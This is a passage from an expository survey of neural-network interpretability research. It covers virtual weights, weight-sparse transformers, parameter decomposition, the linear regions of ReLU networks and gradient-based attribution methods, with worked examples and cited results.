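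There are still far too many weights to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the benefit, but that is still about 8 million of the 331 million, more than the original model had. They doubt that a better way of scoring the weights would help much, and instead place their hope in finding better units than tokens and transcoder features.

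Interference was also the original reason for studying prompts one at a time. On a single prompt, most features are off, so most of the virtual weights are multiplied by zero. The weights show which connections are possible, but finding out which ones matter in this tiny model took half a billion tokens of text.

### Global weights in *Circuit Tracing*

Ameisen and colleagues use "global weights" to mean an account of the connections that holds across all prompts. They tried two ways of removing the interference. One is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of how active the earlier feature is when the later one is on, counting tokens more where the later feature is strongly active. This made the connections of the game-name feature look much more sensible. A second game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee remained, and many of the unrelated features dropped out.

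The adjusted weights have problems too. Many virtual weights that were tiny before the adjustment ended up near the top of the ranking, which suggests that the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together in the text, not only on how the model connects them. The adjustment also handles inhibition badly because it counts only tokens where the later feature is on, so a connection that mostly keeps that feature off gets very little adjusted weight.

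The other way is to look at a narrow task, where static reading worked well. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the features that were active on at least ten of them and looked at the virtual weights between those features. Most of the connections made sense. Features that detect one of the two numbers connect to "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These connect to features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. A study of the single prompt 36 + 59 had already found this sequence, and the virtual weights showed a more general version of it.

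The lookup table features are needed because a single feature cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly from separate features for the two numbers. Its pre-activation would be one amount for the first number plus another for the second, so its pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both of the correct sums gave a positive pre-activation, at least one of the wrong ones would too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. This general conclusion follows from the form of the computation, without any experiment, and no single prompt could support it.

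The virtual weights for addition are as static as those for the game-name feature, but for addition the researchers had used 10,000 prompts to decide which features to look at.

### Describing features from their weights

*Circuit Tracing* suggests that interpreting weights is rather dependent on data, but some features need very little. Most automatic methods for describing features collect texts on which a feature is strongly active and ask a language model what they have in common. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes WeightLens, which needs neither the texts nor the language model that describes them. It looks for tokens whose embeddings have an unusually large dot product with the feature's encoder vector. It adds the tokens that describe any earlier feature with an unusually large virtual weight to this one. It then runs the model being studied on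 these candidate tokens and keeps those that activate the feature.

In GPT-2 Small, 58.8% of the transcoder features got a description that passed this check. The share was lower in two newer models, at 32.7% for Google's Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. In both newer models it was lowest in the middle layers, where many features respond only to specific contexts.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens descriptions of about 250 Gemma features per layer with descriptions from the usual methods. Text written to fit the WeightLens descriptions activated the features at least as well as text written to fit the others. But the WeightLens descriptions were worse at covering all the text that activates a feature, perhaps because a list of tokens leaves out the contexts that also activate it. Where WeightLens found no description, the usual methods did not do well either,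 so these features may just be hard to describe.

The weights are nearly enough to explain a feature that responds to particular words, and the final check uses only very short inputs. They are not enough for a feature that responds to context, because the context reaches it through attention.

### Models with very few weights

One can train a model to have few connections from the start, rather than filter the connections of an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

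They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do a given task, replacing everything else with its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, these parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding parts of ordinary models that predict code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the detector to locate the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the string. The components involved have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that one could understand the mechanism without starting from a particular task.

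A static reading of a circuit for closing nested lists was tested on new inputs. According to this reading, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

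These models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori, which found that circuits of this type can be small and readable without matching what the model computes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights. They set one weight to zero, run the model over a body of text and find the places where its predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions to test for features these places might have in common, for example that the current token is "import" or "from".

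To test a function, they switch the weight back on only where the function returns true. The function passes if this undoes at least 75% of the damage and if switching the weight on only where the function returns false undoes at most 25%. A function that returns true on more than half of all tokens doesn't count, because it would pass too easily.

On text the language model had not seen, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed. For a pair of models that Drori trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the ordinary one, and for Pythia-70m, another ordinary model, the figure was 0.4%. Even single neurons in the sparse models can have separable parts. One neuron that is active on numbers has nine nonzero incoming weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits.

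Fifteen percent is not a lot, but the functions can refer only to nearby tokens, not to meaning, so a better language for descriptions might raise it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that their descriptions identify when a weight matters, not what it computes. Each description covers all inputs but comes from running the model on text, so this is static reading only in a loose sense.

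### Splitting the weights by when the model needs them

Single weights in ordinary models are mostly unreadable, so researchers use parameter decomposition to try to split the weights into more readable pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) says that the pieces should add up to the original weights, that each input should need as few of them as possible, and that each piece should be as simple as possible.

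A ReLU network already selects among its weights in a crude way on each input, because the weights leading out of a switched-off neuron have no effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one illustration of why a network does not need all its weights at once. The paper divides the weights into pieces that can span several neurons or attention heads. Each piece is a matrix that responds to one direction in its input and adds to one direction in its output. For every token, a separate network estimates how necessary each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. This estimate works rather like a gate, but it applies to part of a weight matrix instead of a neuron.

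If a piece of the model is unnecessary, shrinking it by any amount, in any combination with other unnecessary pieces, should not change the output. Removing all the unnecessary pieces together is too weak a test, because two pieces with large opposite effects could cancel out, even though removing just one would change the output a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search during training for the combinations that change the output most. They hope that the pieces that pass this test on each input will together describe the whole model.

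The method split 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 had any effect. On an average token, the model needed 205 of those 10,000, or 2.1%.

These pieces do not quite suffice. Using only the needed pieces raises the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for counting a piece as needed. The original model reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. The search for damaging combinations also still succeeds if it runs long enough. After 20 steps the output probabilities have changed noticeably, and after 160 they are almost unrelated to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

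The method degraded the model's predictions less than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when both methods trained on the same objectives, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they had not trained for. The method's pieces are parts of the model's real weights, which let Bushnaq and colleagues edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. The edit had the effect they intended.

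## The region where the formula holds

The formula at an input is exact as long as every hidden pre-activation keeps its sign. While the earlier gates keep their values, each pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so the requirement that it keep its sign is a linear inequality. A network with a thousand hidden neurons has a thousand of these inequalities, and the region is the set of inputs that satisfy them all.

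Each inequality is satisfied by the points on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. If two points satisfy an inequality, so does every point on the straight line between them. The region contains the points that satisfy all the inequalities, so it has the same property, which means it is convex. Chu and colleagues prove this for any piecewise linear activation function. So if two photographs have the same activation pattern, every blend of the two has it too, and the same formula applies to all of them.

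### The walls around one input

At A = (3, 1) in the example network, the first three hidden neurons are on and the last is off, which gives four conditions.

| Neuron | Pre-activation at A | Condition | Distance from A to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | x₁ − x₂ > 0 | 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 |
| z₂ | 2 | x₁ + x₂ − 2 > 0 | 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 |
| u₁ | 3 | x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 > 0 | 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 |
| u₂ | −1 | 2x₂ − 3 < 0, or x₂ < 1.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

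The distance from A to the boundary where a pre-activation reaches zero is the size of the pre-activation divided by the length of its gradient, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. That length is the fastest rate at which the pre-activation can change as the input moves. For u₁ it is √10, or about 3.16 per unit of distance, so an input that starts at A has to move at least 3/3.16 before u₁ reaches zero. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) and *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) both give this distance formula. The local linear formula is exact at every point closer to A than the smallest of these distances.

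One of the four conditions, the one on u₁, is redundant because the conditions on z₁ and u₂ guarantee it. If x₁ is greater than x₂, then x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 is greater than 3 − 2x₂, which is positive whenever x₂ is below 1.5. The wall of u₁ touches the region only at the corner (1.5, 1.5). It is closer to A than the walls of z₁ and z₂, but its nearest point to A, (2.7, 1.9), is outside the region. In general, an inequality is redundant if no input breaks it while satisfying all the others, and linear programming can check this. Chu and colleagues drop the redundant inequalities before they interpret the rest.

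The distance to the nearest wall is how far the formula holds in the worst direction, and it may hold much farther in others. From A, x₂ can rise only to 1.5 but can fall to −1. With x₂ at 1, x₁ can fall to 1 and rise without limit, so the formula is still exact at (1000, 1). For each pre-activation that approaches zero along a straight path, dividing its size by its rate of approach gives a distance, and the path leaves the region at the smallest of these distances. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, repeat this calculation at each wall to list all the regions on a path.

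Walls in later layers can bend. The wall of u₂ follows x₂ = 1.5 to (1.5, 1.5), where z₁ switches off, and then follows x₁ + x₂ = 3. Hanin and Rolnick's *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) calls such walls "bent hyperplanes" and shows that they bend only where they meet the wall of an earlier neuron. The distance formula treats each wall as if it continued straight, so it can be wrong for a wall that bends before its nearest point. It is always right for the nearest wall, because no wall can bend before the input has crossed some wall.

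### What a wall's coefficients explain

Each wall has its own coefficients, which help explain why the input is on this side of it. The coefficients of u₂ at A are 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The last neuron is off because x₂ is too low, and a small change in x₁ does not affect it.

Chu and colleagues display these coefficients as pictures for their clothing classifiers. In the boot and bag network they trained without negative weights, the region with the most images has two walls after they remove redundant ones. One wall's picture shows boot features and the other's shows bag features. An image is in the region if it matches both pictures well enough.

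Being in this region does little to explain why the network classifies an image as a boot, because 7,988 of the 8,000 training images are in it, including both boots and bags. The region's boundaries help more in explaining the exceptions. Three bags share a region with no other training images, partly because they do not match the boot picture well enough.

### Activation regions and linear regions

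Crossing a wall always changes the activation pattern, but it doesn't always change the formula. Suppose we add a neuron to the first layer of the example network, with pre-activation x₁ − 3.2 and outgoing weights of zero. The network still computes the same function, so the linear region, where a single formula holds, is unchanged. But the new neuron's wall, x₁ = 3.2, cuts A's activation region in two, and the distance from A to the nearest wall drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The distance to the nearest wall can therefore understate how far the formula holds, though it never overstates it.

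Hanin and Rolnick prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions. They also note that much of the literature ignores the difference, although linear regions, unlike activation regions, need not be convex. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) treat the two as the same because they assume that switching one neuron always changes the formula. They say this holds for all weights outside a set of measure zero.

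Different activation patterns can share the same linear formula. If every neuron in some layer is off for a range of inputs, the walls of earlier neurons within that range have no effect on the output, and this remains true if the weights change slightly. Patel and Montúfar's formula for the density of walls avoids this problem by counting a neuron only where a path of active neurons connects it to the output. On real data, the difference between the number of patterns and the number of linear formulas may be small. Lee and colleagues counted both the activation patterns and the distinct sets of coefficients among 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and the two counts agreed.

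### How many regions there are

With N hidden neurons there are 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, but many of them impose conditions that no input can satisfy together. The example network has 7 regions out of a possible 16. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler case, with two neurons whose pre-activations are x + y + 1 and x + y. The second can never be on while the first is off, so only three of the four patterns occur.

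Some deep networks have exponentially many regions. Hanin and Rolnick discuss a known construction that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons. When they added a little random noise to its weights and biases, most of the linear pieces disappeared. Networks with that many regions seem to need very precise weights, which training is unlikely to produce.

In randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line segment provably grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In experiments on MNIST, the number of regions along a line started very close to the number of neurons and stayed near it through 20 passes over the training data.

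A flat two-dimensional slice of input space contains roughly N²/2 regions, where N is the number of neurons. For a network with 96 hidden neurons and two inputs, that is about 4,608 regions, compared with 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, conceivable activation patterns. Training such a network to memorise random labels, where extra regions should help, increased the number of regions by only a small factor. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports a similar gap for networks of depth 4 and width 128, which it estimates have about 7,060 regions, against a theoretical limit of 4.4 × 10¹⁵.

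The training objective also affects the number and size of the regions. On a two-dimensional toy data set, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) found the most regions in an ordinary classifier. The regions were largest on average in a self-distillation model, which learns without labels by matching the outputs of another version of itself.

These results are less reassuring for explanations than they sound, because they concern lines, planes and networks with few inputs. Hanin and Rolnick's general bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume is

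(T × number of neurons)ᵈ / d!

where d is the number of inputs and T is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. This applies when there are at least as many neurons as inputs. With fewer neurons, the bound goes back to 2ᴺ. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and 192 hidden neurons is in that position, so the theorem rules out nothing beyond the obvious limit. As Sattelberg and colleagues note, image networks often have a thousand inputs or more, and even growth that is polynomial in the number of neurons then gives an enormous number of regions.

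Lee and colleagues' ordinary digit network classified 98% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and no two of those images lay in the same linear region.

### How close the nearest wall is

A network with more neurons has more boundaries between linear regions, so the boundary nearest to an input tends to be closer. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, in a randomly initialised network, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. In their MNIST networks, the average distance multiplied by the number of neurons stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 throughout training. For a network with 192 neurons, that is an average distance between about 0.002 and 0.008.

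Lee and colleagues also measured distance as the smallest change to any single pixel that moves the image out of its region. In the ordinary digit network, the median was 0.0053. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 shades of grey, one step is about 0.004, so changing one well-chosen pixel by two shades, which nobody would notice, is enough to move a typical digit out of its region.

For larger networks, computing exact distances to region boundaries takes a lot of computation, so researchers count nearby boundaries instead. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) runs the network on points a short distance from an input in several perpendicular directions, then counts the neurons that are on for some of these points and off for others. The paper examines how this count depends on "massive activations", a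 few entries in a network's internal vectors that are far larger than the rest. To do this, it sets the four to six largest activations to zero and compares the result with zeroing the same number of random activations.

| Model | Walls near an input | Largest activations zeroed | Random activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | 48 | 62 | 47 |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | 12 | 43 | 12 |
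| Pythia 160M (general text) | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 |

Their explanation is that one huge entry, multiplied by its weight, can dominate a neuron's pre-activation and keep it so far from zero that small changes to the other entries can't switch the neuron on or off. The experiment supports this, but zeroing the largest activations also damaged the models. The small GPT's accuracy fell from 63% to 26%, so some of the new boundaries may result from general disruption. Pythia also uses GELU, whose gate changes gradually, so a sign change there does not mark a sharp boundary.

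The number of walls near the data also changes during training. Humayun and colleagues found in 2024 that it falls, rises and then falls again over very long training. During the last fall, which they call region migration, networks become harder to fool with small adversarial changes to the input. In much shorter training runs, Hanin and Rolnick saw a slight fall and then a rebound, which may be the first part of the same process. Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the last fall to massive activations, because the two appear together in every type of network they trained.

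### How much the formula changes at a wall

When an input crosses one neuron's wall, the formula gains or loses a single term. This term is the neuron's linear formula multiplied by the coefficient that the later layers give to its output. For u₂ in the example network, the term is 6x₂ − 9, the difference between B's formula and A's. The term is zero at the wall, so the output doesn't jump.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) infers from a small number of differing gates that the network's representations have only "subtle, low-dimensional differences". The differences are low-dimensional because switching one gate changes the formula's coefficients by a multiple of the neuron's own coefficients, but they need not be subtle. The change is large if the neuron's pre-activation varies steeply with the input and later layers weight its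 output heavily, whereas switching the gate of the redundant neuron added earlier changes nothing.

Gamba and colleagues tested whether the number of regions is a good guide to how nonlinear a network is, using two kinds of image classifier, VGG8 and ResNet18. They shifted each of 1,024 CIFAR-10 training images by a few pixels in eight directions and joined the shifted copies of each image into a closed path of straight segments. Along each path, they counted the regions and measured how far the network's outputs departed from a straight line between their values at the ends of each segment.

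The two measurements were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27 depending on the network and how it was trained. Networks trained to memorise wrong labels departed further from straight lines on at least 99% of the paths, as expected, but the number of regions rose on most paths in ResNet18 and fell on nearly all paths in VGG8.

In ResNet18s trained on data with a fifth of the labels wrong, the number of regions kept rising with network width. The departure from linearity peaked at about the width where the network could just fit all the labels, then fell. The widest networks therefore had the most regions, but the formulas in neighbouring regions behaved more alike than they did near the peak.

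Patel and Montúfar's theory fits this finding. They prove that the density of walls near the data limits how much the network's output can vary there. The output therefore can't vary much if there are few walls, but it may still be nearly flat if there are many.

The distance to the nearest wall can therefore greatly understate how far a formula remains useful as an explanation. The formula may stop being exact after an invisible change to the input and still be a good approximation well beyond it. The evidence is indirect, however, because Gamba and colleagues compared outputs along particular paths, and two formulas can agree along a path but have quite different coefficients for changes in other directions. Sattelberg and colleagues compared the coefficients themselves in networks trained on MNIST. They grouped similar formulas and kept much of the networks' accuracy, so at least some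 of the formulas were redundant.

### Training for larger regions

If the regions are too small, one can train the network to have larger ones. The distance to a wall is the size of a pre-activation divided by the length of its gradient, so training should make the first larger and the second smaller. Lee and colleagues first tried to maximise the smallest distance directly. This was hard to optimise, partly because only the nearest neuron gets any training signal. Their final method, ROLL, adds a penalty for each hidden neuron and averages it over many neurons or all of them:

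penalty = (length of the gradient)² + C × max(0, 1 − |pre-activation|)

The first part makes the pre-activation change slowly as the input changes. The second part pushes the pre-activation to be at least 1 away from zero, in either direction, and the constant C sets the weight of this second part.

This requires the gradient of every hidden neuron, and backpropagation would take a separate pass for each. Lee and colleagues instead hold the gates at their values for the image, which makes the network linear. They run it once with all inputs at zero, then once for each pixel with that pixel at 1 and the rest at zero. Subtracting the neurons' values in the first run from their values in a pixel's run gives every neuron's coefficient for that pixel. All 785 runs can be done in parallel.

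On the digit network, an ordinary training step took 1.3 milliseconds. With the full penalty, it took 312 milliseconds using backpropagation and 27 using the parallel runs. Estimating the penalty from three randomly chosen pixels reduced the time to 3 milliseconds and gave similar results.

The median single-pixel change needed to reach the region's boundary rose from 0.0053 to 0.053 with accuracy still at 98%, and to 0.16 if accuracy could drop to 97%. A change of 0.16 is about 40 shades of grey, which is easy to see. A recurrent network that identified speakers from recorded vowels had regions about four times larger at the same accuracy.

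Larger regions did not lead to many shared explanations. The 10,000 test digits still fell into 9,986 regions in the network with 98% accuracy and 8,523 in the one with 97%. Some regions in the less accurate network contained different digits that look alike, such as a 1 and a 7.

The gains also look much smaller in a larger network. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on photographs with about 270,000 input values, too many to compute exact distances. Instead, they searched the neighbourhood of each image for the largest change in the coefficients. ROLL reduced the median of this change by only 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047, with accuracy practically unchanged. ROLL also can't help explain a network already trained without it, and neither can the constraints that Chu and colleagues used to get readable coefficients.

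### Small changes to the weights

Training, fine-tuning and rounding all change the weights, so an explanation may not survive them. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) prove in *Regime Change Hypothesis* that for almost all weights and almost all inputs, a small enough change to the weights leaves the input's activation pattern intact. Each pre-activation changes continuously with the weights, and for almost every input none of them is exactly zero. Since there are finitely many neurons, a small enough change switches none of them.

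How small a change to the network must be to preserve the activation pattern depends on the input, and the explanation can change even when the pattern does not. In the example network, raising the bias of u₂ from −1 to −0.1 leaves both the pattern and the formula at A unchanged, because u₂ is still off. But the wall moves from x₂ = 1.5 to x₂ = 1.05, only 0.05 away from A. Changing a weight that leads out of an active neuron would usually change the formula itself, even if the pattern stayed the same.

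*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) fixes a set of inputs and divides the space of possible weights into regions. Within a region, changing the weights doesn't change any of those inputs' patterns. Keeping the patterns of a few inputs is a weaker requirement than keeping the network's whole list of possible patterns.

Finkel and colleagues describe exceptions where arbitrarily small changes to the weights change the full list of patterns. In a network without biases, two first-layer neurons with exactly opposite weights share a wall and are never on together. Tilting one wall even slightly opens a narrow wedge where both are on, which adds a new pattern to the list. An input well away from the wall still keeps its own pattern if the tilt is slight.

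Pérez-Corral and colleagues then asked when activation patterns settle during training. After each batch, they recorded the average change in the weights and the share of gates that had changed state on a fixed set of validation examples. They rescaled both curves to a common range and compared their averages over all of training, for 18 combinations of model and data set. In the transformers, they tracked only the gates in the MLP layers, which used ReLU.

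By this measure, the weights kept changing 3.85 times as much as the patterns on average. The ratio ranged from 12 for GPT-2 and 11 for an image transformer down to between 0.7 and 1.2 for the four plain networks without convolution or attention. In the plain network with the lowest ratio, which was trained on MNIST, the patterns settled later than the weights.

Each curve is relative to its own peak, so the ratios do not measure settling times. They also depend on the optimiser. Pérez-Corral and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, and AdamW, which they used for the transformers, tends to take steps of similar size at a constant rate. In the GPT-2 run, the weight changes stayed close to their peak throughout, which accounts for part of the high ratio. GPT-2's gates switched much less often after early training, but a formula computed at that later stage would still have gone out of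 date as the weights changed.

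## Reading importance scores off the formula

The local linear formula has one coefficient per input, so it seems to offer what most people want from an explanation, a score for how important each input was. The two usual ways of getting these scores from the formula often give different answers about which inputs matter.

### Sensitivity and contribution

An input's coefficient measures how sensitive the output is to that input, and the coefficient times the input's value measures the input's contribution. At A = (3, 1) in the example network, the formula is x₁ − 3x₂ + 3. The output is three times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁, but their contributions are −3 and +3 respectively. By that measure, the two inputs are equally important and cancel out. Adding the constant, 3, gives the output of 3.

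Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call the two kinds of score local and global attribution, and observe that in practical networks they nearly always pick out entirely different inputs. The two can disagree without contradiction because they have different uses. A loan applicant who wants a better credit score needs the coefficients, while an auditor who wants to know what produced the current credit score needs the contributions.

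Both scores depend on how we measure the inputs. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its coefficient by 1,000 but doesn't change its contribution. Moving the zero point of a scale, as in the earlier temperature example, changes the contribution but not the coefficient.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this with two digit classifiers that compute the same function. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other takes values from −1 to 0. The two networks produce identical pictures of the coefficients but different pictures of the contributions. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that the usual encoding also favours bright pixels. A black pixel has the value 0, so it always contributes 0, even if the network recognises a handwritten zero partly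 by its dark middle.

### The constant

The constant comes from the biases. Each bias affects the output through the neurons that are on, and it contributes its value times the gradient of the output with respect to that bias. Here is the full breakdown for A and for B = (3, 1.8), where the last neuron is also on.

| Source | Value at A | Value at B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| x₂ | −3 × 1 = −3 | 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 |
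| Bias of z₂ (−2) | −1 × −2 = 2 | 2 × −2 = −4 |
| Bias of u₁ (1) | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Bias of u₂ (−1) | 0 × −1 = 0 | 3 × −1 = −3 |
| Output | 3 | 2.4 |

The bias of z₂ is −2 for both inputs, but it adds 2 to the output at A and subtracts 4 at B. At A, it affects the output only through u₁, with a weight of −1. At B, it also affects the output through u₂, with a weight of 3, so its total weight is 2. The constant is therefore 3 in one region and −6 in the other.

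In an ordinary linear model, the constant is the same for every input, so leaving it out doesn't affect comparisons between inputs. In a network, the constant can change from one input to another, so leaving it out can make comparisons very misleading. Here, the scores without the constant add up to 0 at A and 8.4 at B, which wrongly suggests that B's output is much higher, when it is actually lower than A's.

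The constant can also produce most of the output in trained networks. Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023), in *SpecXAI*, trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input after passing it through a narrow layer, on pictures of rotated squares. The bias terms produced most of each square, and the terms that multiply the input only corrected the edges. The squares overlap in the middle whatever their rotation, which may be why a constant could produce so much of them. But in an autoencoder for three-dimensional car shapes, the biases of the last two layers also produced most of the shape.

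Böhle and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a classifier's top two logits came from biases, and found that it depended on the kind of normalization layer. With BatchNorm or InstanceNorm, biases accounted for most of the gap in many cases, so scores for the pixels alone would leave most of it unexplained. With LayerNorm, biases did not seem to decide the outcome, and with a variant called PositionNorm, they tended to favour the runner-up.

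One remedy is to train networks without biases. Doubling the input of such a ReLU network doubles every pre-activation and leaves every gate unchanged, so the output doubles too. The formula then has no constant, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. However, the network can no longer change its classification when all the inputs are scaled by the same positive factor, because all the logits are scaled by that factor too.

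Böhle and colleagues compared 11 conventional classifiers for ImageNet, a large standard set of photographs, with and without biases. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points for VGG-11 and 7.3 for ResNet-101, a more mixed result than the minor loss they describe.

### Full gradients and an impossibility result

Srinivas and Fleuret instead keep the biases and give them scores of their own. Their full-gradient decomposition is the table above in general form:

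output = sum of (gradient × value) over all inputs + sum of (gradient × value) over all biases

The proof uses the doubling argument. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. If we add one such input for every bias, the network has no biases left, so all the contributions add up to the output.

The decomposition also covers implicit biases, which are not listed as bias parameters. For example, BatchNorm subtracts a running average from its inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret found that such implicit biases were often much larger than the explicit ones. For a smooth nonlinearity, they also count as a bias the difference between its output and its slope times the pre-activation.

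At x = 2, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has output 1 and gradient 0, so both usual scores for x are 0. The full gradient assigns the whole output to the constant 1 outside the ReLU. This describes the computation accurately, but it might not satisfy someone who wants to know why the output is 1 rather than 0. The output is 1 because x is large enough to switch the neuron off, and no term in the sum represents that.

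Could a cleverer method fit everything into one score per input? Srinivas and Fleuret prove that it could not, if we want the scores to have two properties:

- They are fixed within a region, meaning that they depend only on the coefficients and constant that apply there.
- They are complete, meaning that some rule, the same for all networks, can recover the output from the scores and the input. The scores need not simply add up to the output.

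The proof is by counting. With D inputs, a region's formula has D coefficients and a constant, for a total of D + 1 numbers. If the scores are fixed within the region, those D + 1 numbers determine the D scores, so two different formulas must share the same scores. At an input where these formulas give different outputs, the rule receives the same scores and the same input in both cases, so it cannot return the right output for both. For instance, if the scores are the coefficients, x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 and x₁ − 3x₂ + 5 both have the scores 1 and −3, but their outputs at A are 3 and 5.

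The proof's counting step relies on an unstated assumption that the scores change continuously as the formula changes. Without this assumption, D scores would be enough, because one could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits. Nobody would want to read scores encoded this way, so the gap doesn't matter in practice.

Srinivas and Fleuret also extend the result to methods that explain the difference between the network's outputs for the input and for a baseline, such as an all-black image. The result does not apply to networks without biases, or to purely linear models when we compare with a baseline, because the constant cancels. The constant also cancels when the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

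The coefficients are fixed within a region but are not complete. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline, are complete but can rank two inputs differently at different points in the same region. The contribution scores vary within a region and, in a network with biases, are incomplete because they omit the constant. Dividing the constant equally among the inputs would make them complete, but there is no reason to think an equal split is correct.

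Full gradients have both properties because they include scores for the biases, but these extra scores make them long. For image classifiers, Srinivas and Fleuret condense full gradients into a single picture called FullGrad. A convolution applies its bias at every position, so the bias scores also form pictures. FullGrad takes the absolute values of these pictures, rescales them and adds them to the picture for the pixels. The scores in the combined picture no longer add up to the output, as the impossibility result suggests.

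FullGrad still did well in tests. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the pixels that each method rated least important, FullGrad's choices changed the output least. When they removed the pixels rated most important and retrained the network, FullGrad's choices reduced accuracy most. But it did badly at picking which pixels to delete to turn an 8 into a 3, because this requires knowing whether a pixel counts for or against a class, and taking absolute values removes that information. Keeping the signs improved results on this task but worsened them on the others. Srinivas and Fleuret advise choosing the processing according to the measure that matters for the application. This is practical, but success on a measure is weak evidence of faithfulness when the processing was chosen to suit that measure.

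### Why the score for one logit is not enough

So far the output has been a single number, but a classifier has one logit per class, and people often explain its prediction with the gradient of the winning class's logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the predicted probabilities barely constrain this gradient. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds that function's gradient to every logit's gradient.

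Suppose the example network's output is the logit for "yes" and the logit for "no" is always 0. Near A, the "yes" logit is x₁ − 3x₂ + 3. Adding 3x₂ − x₁ to both logits leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged for every input, but the "yes" logit near A becomes the constant 3. Anyone who looked only at that logit's coefficients, which are now both 0, would conclude that neither input had any effect.

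*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports a modification of VGG19, a standard image classifier, that exploits this weakness. After the modification, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class, while heatmaps based on the probabilities stayed the same. Someone could therefore hide from an auditor what a classifier relies on without changing its predictions.

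It also raises the question of why single-logit gradients often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each logit may also roughly measure how typical an image is of its class, though training does not require this. The gradient would then highlight typical features. They trained versions of an image classifier whose logits tracked typicality better or worse than usual. Better tracking gave clearer gradients that were better at identifying unimportant pixels, but it lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

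They also used each version's gradients to choose unimportant pixels for the ordinary network, and the gradients of the better-matched version did better than the ordinary network's own. This suggests that a picture can score well on this kind of test by highlighting the object in the image, even if the picture describes a different network.

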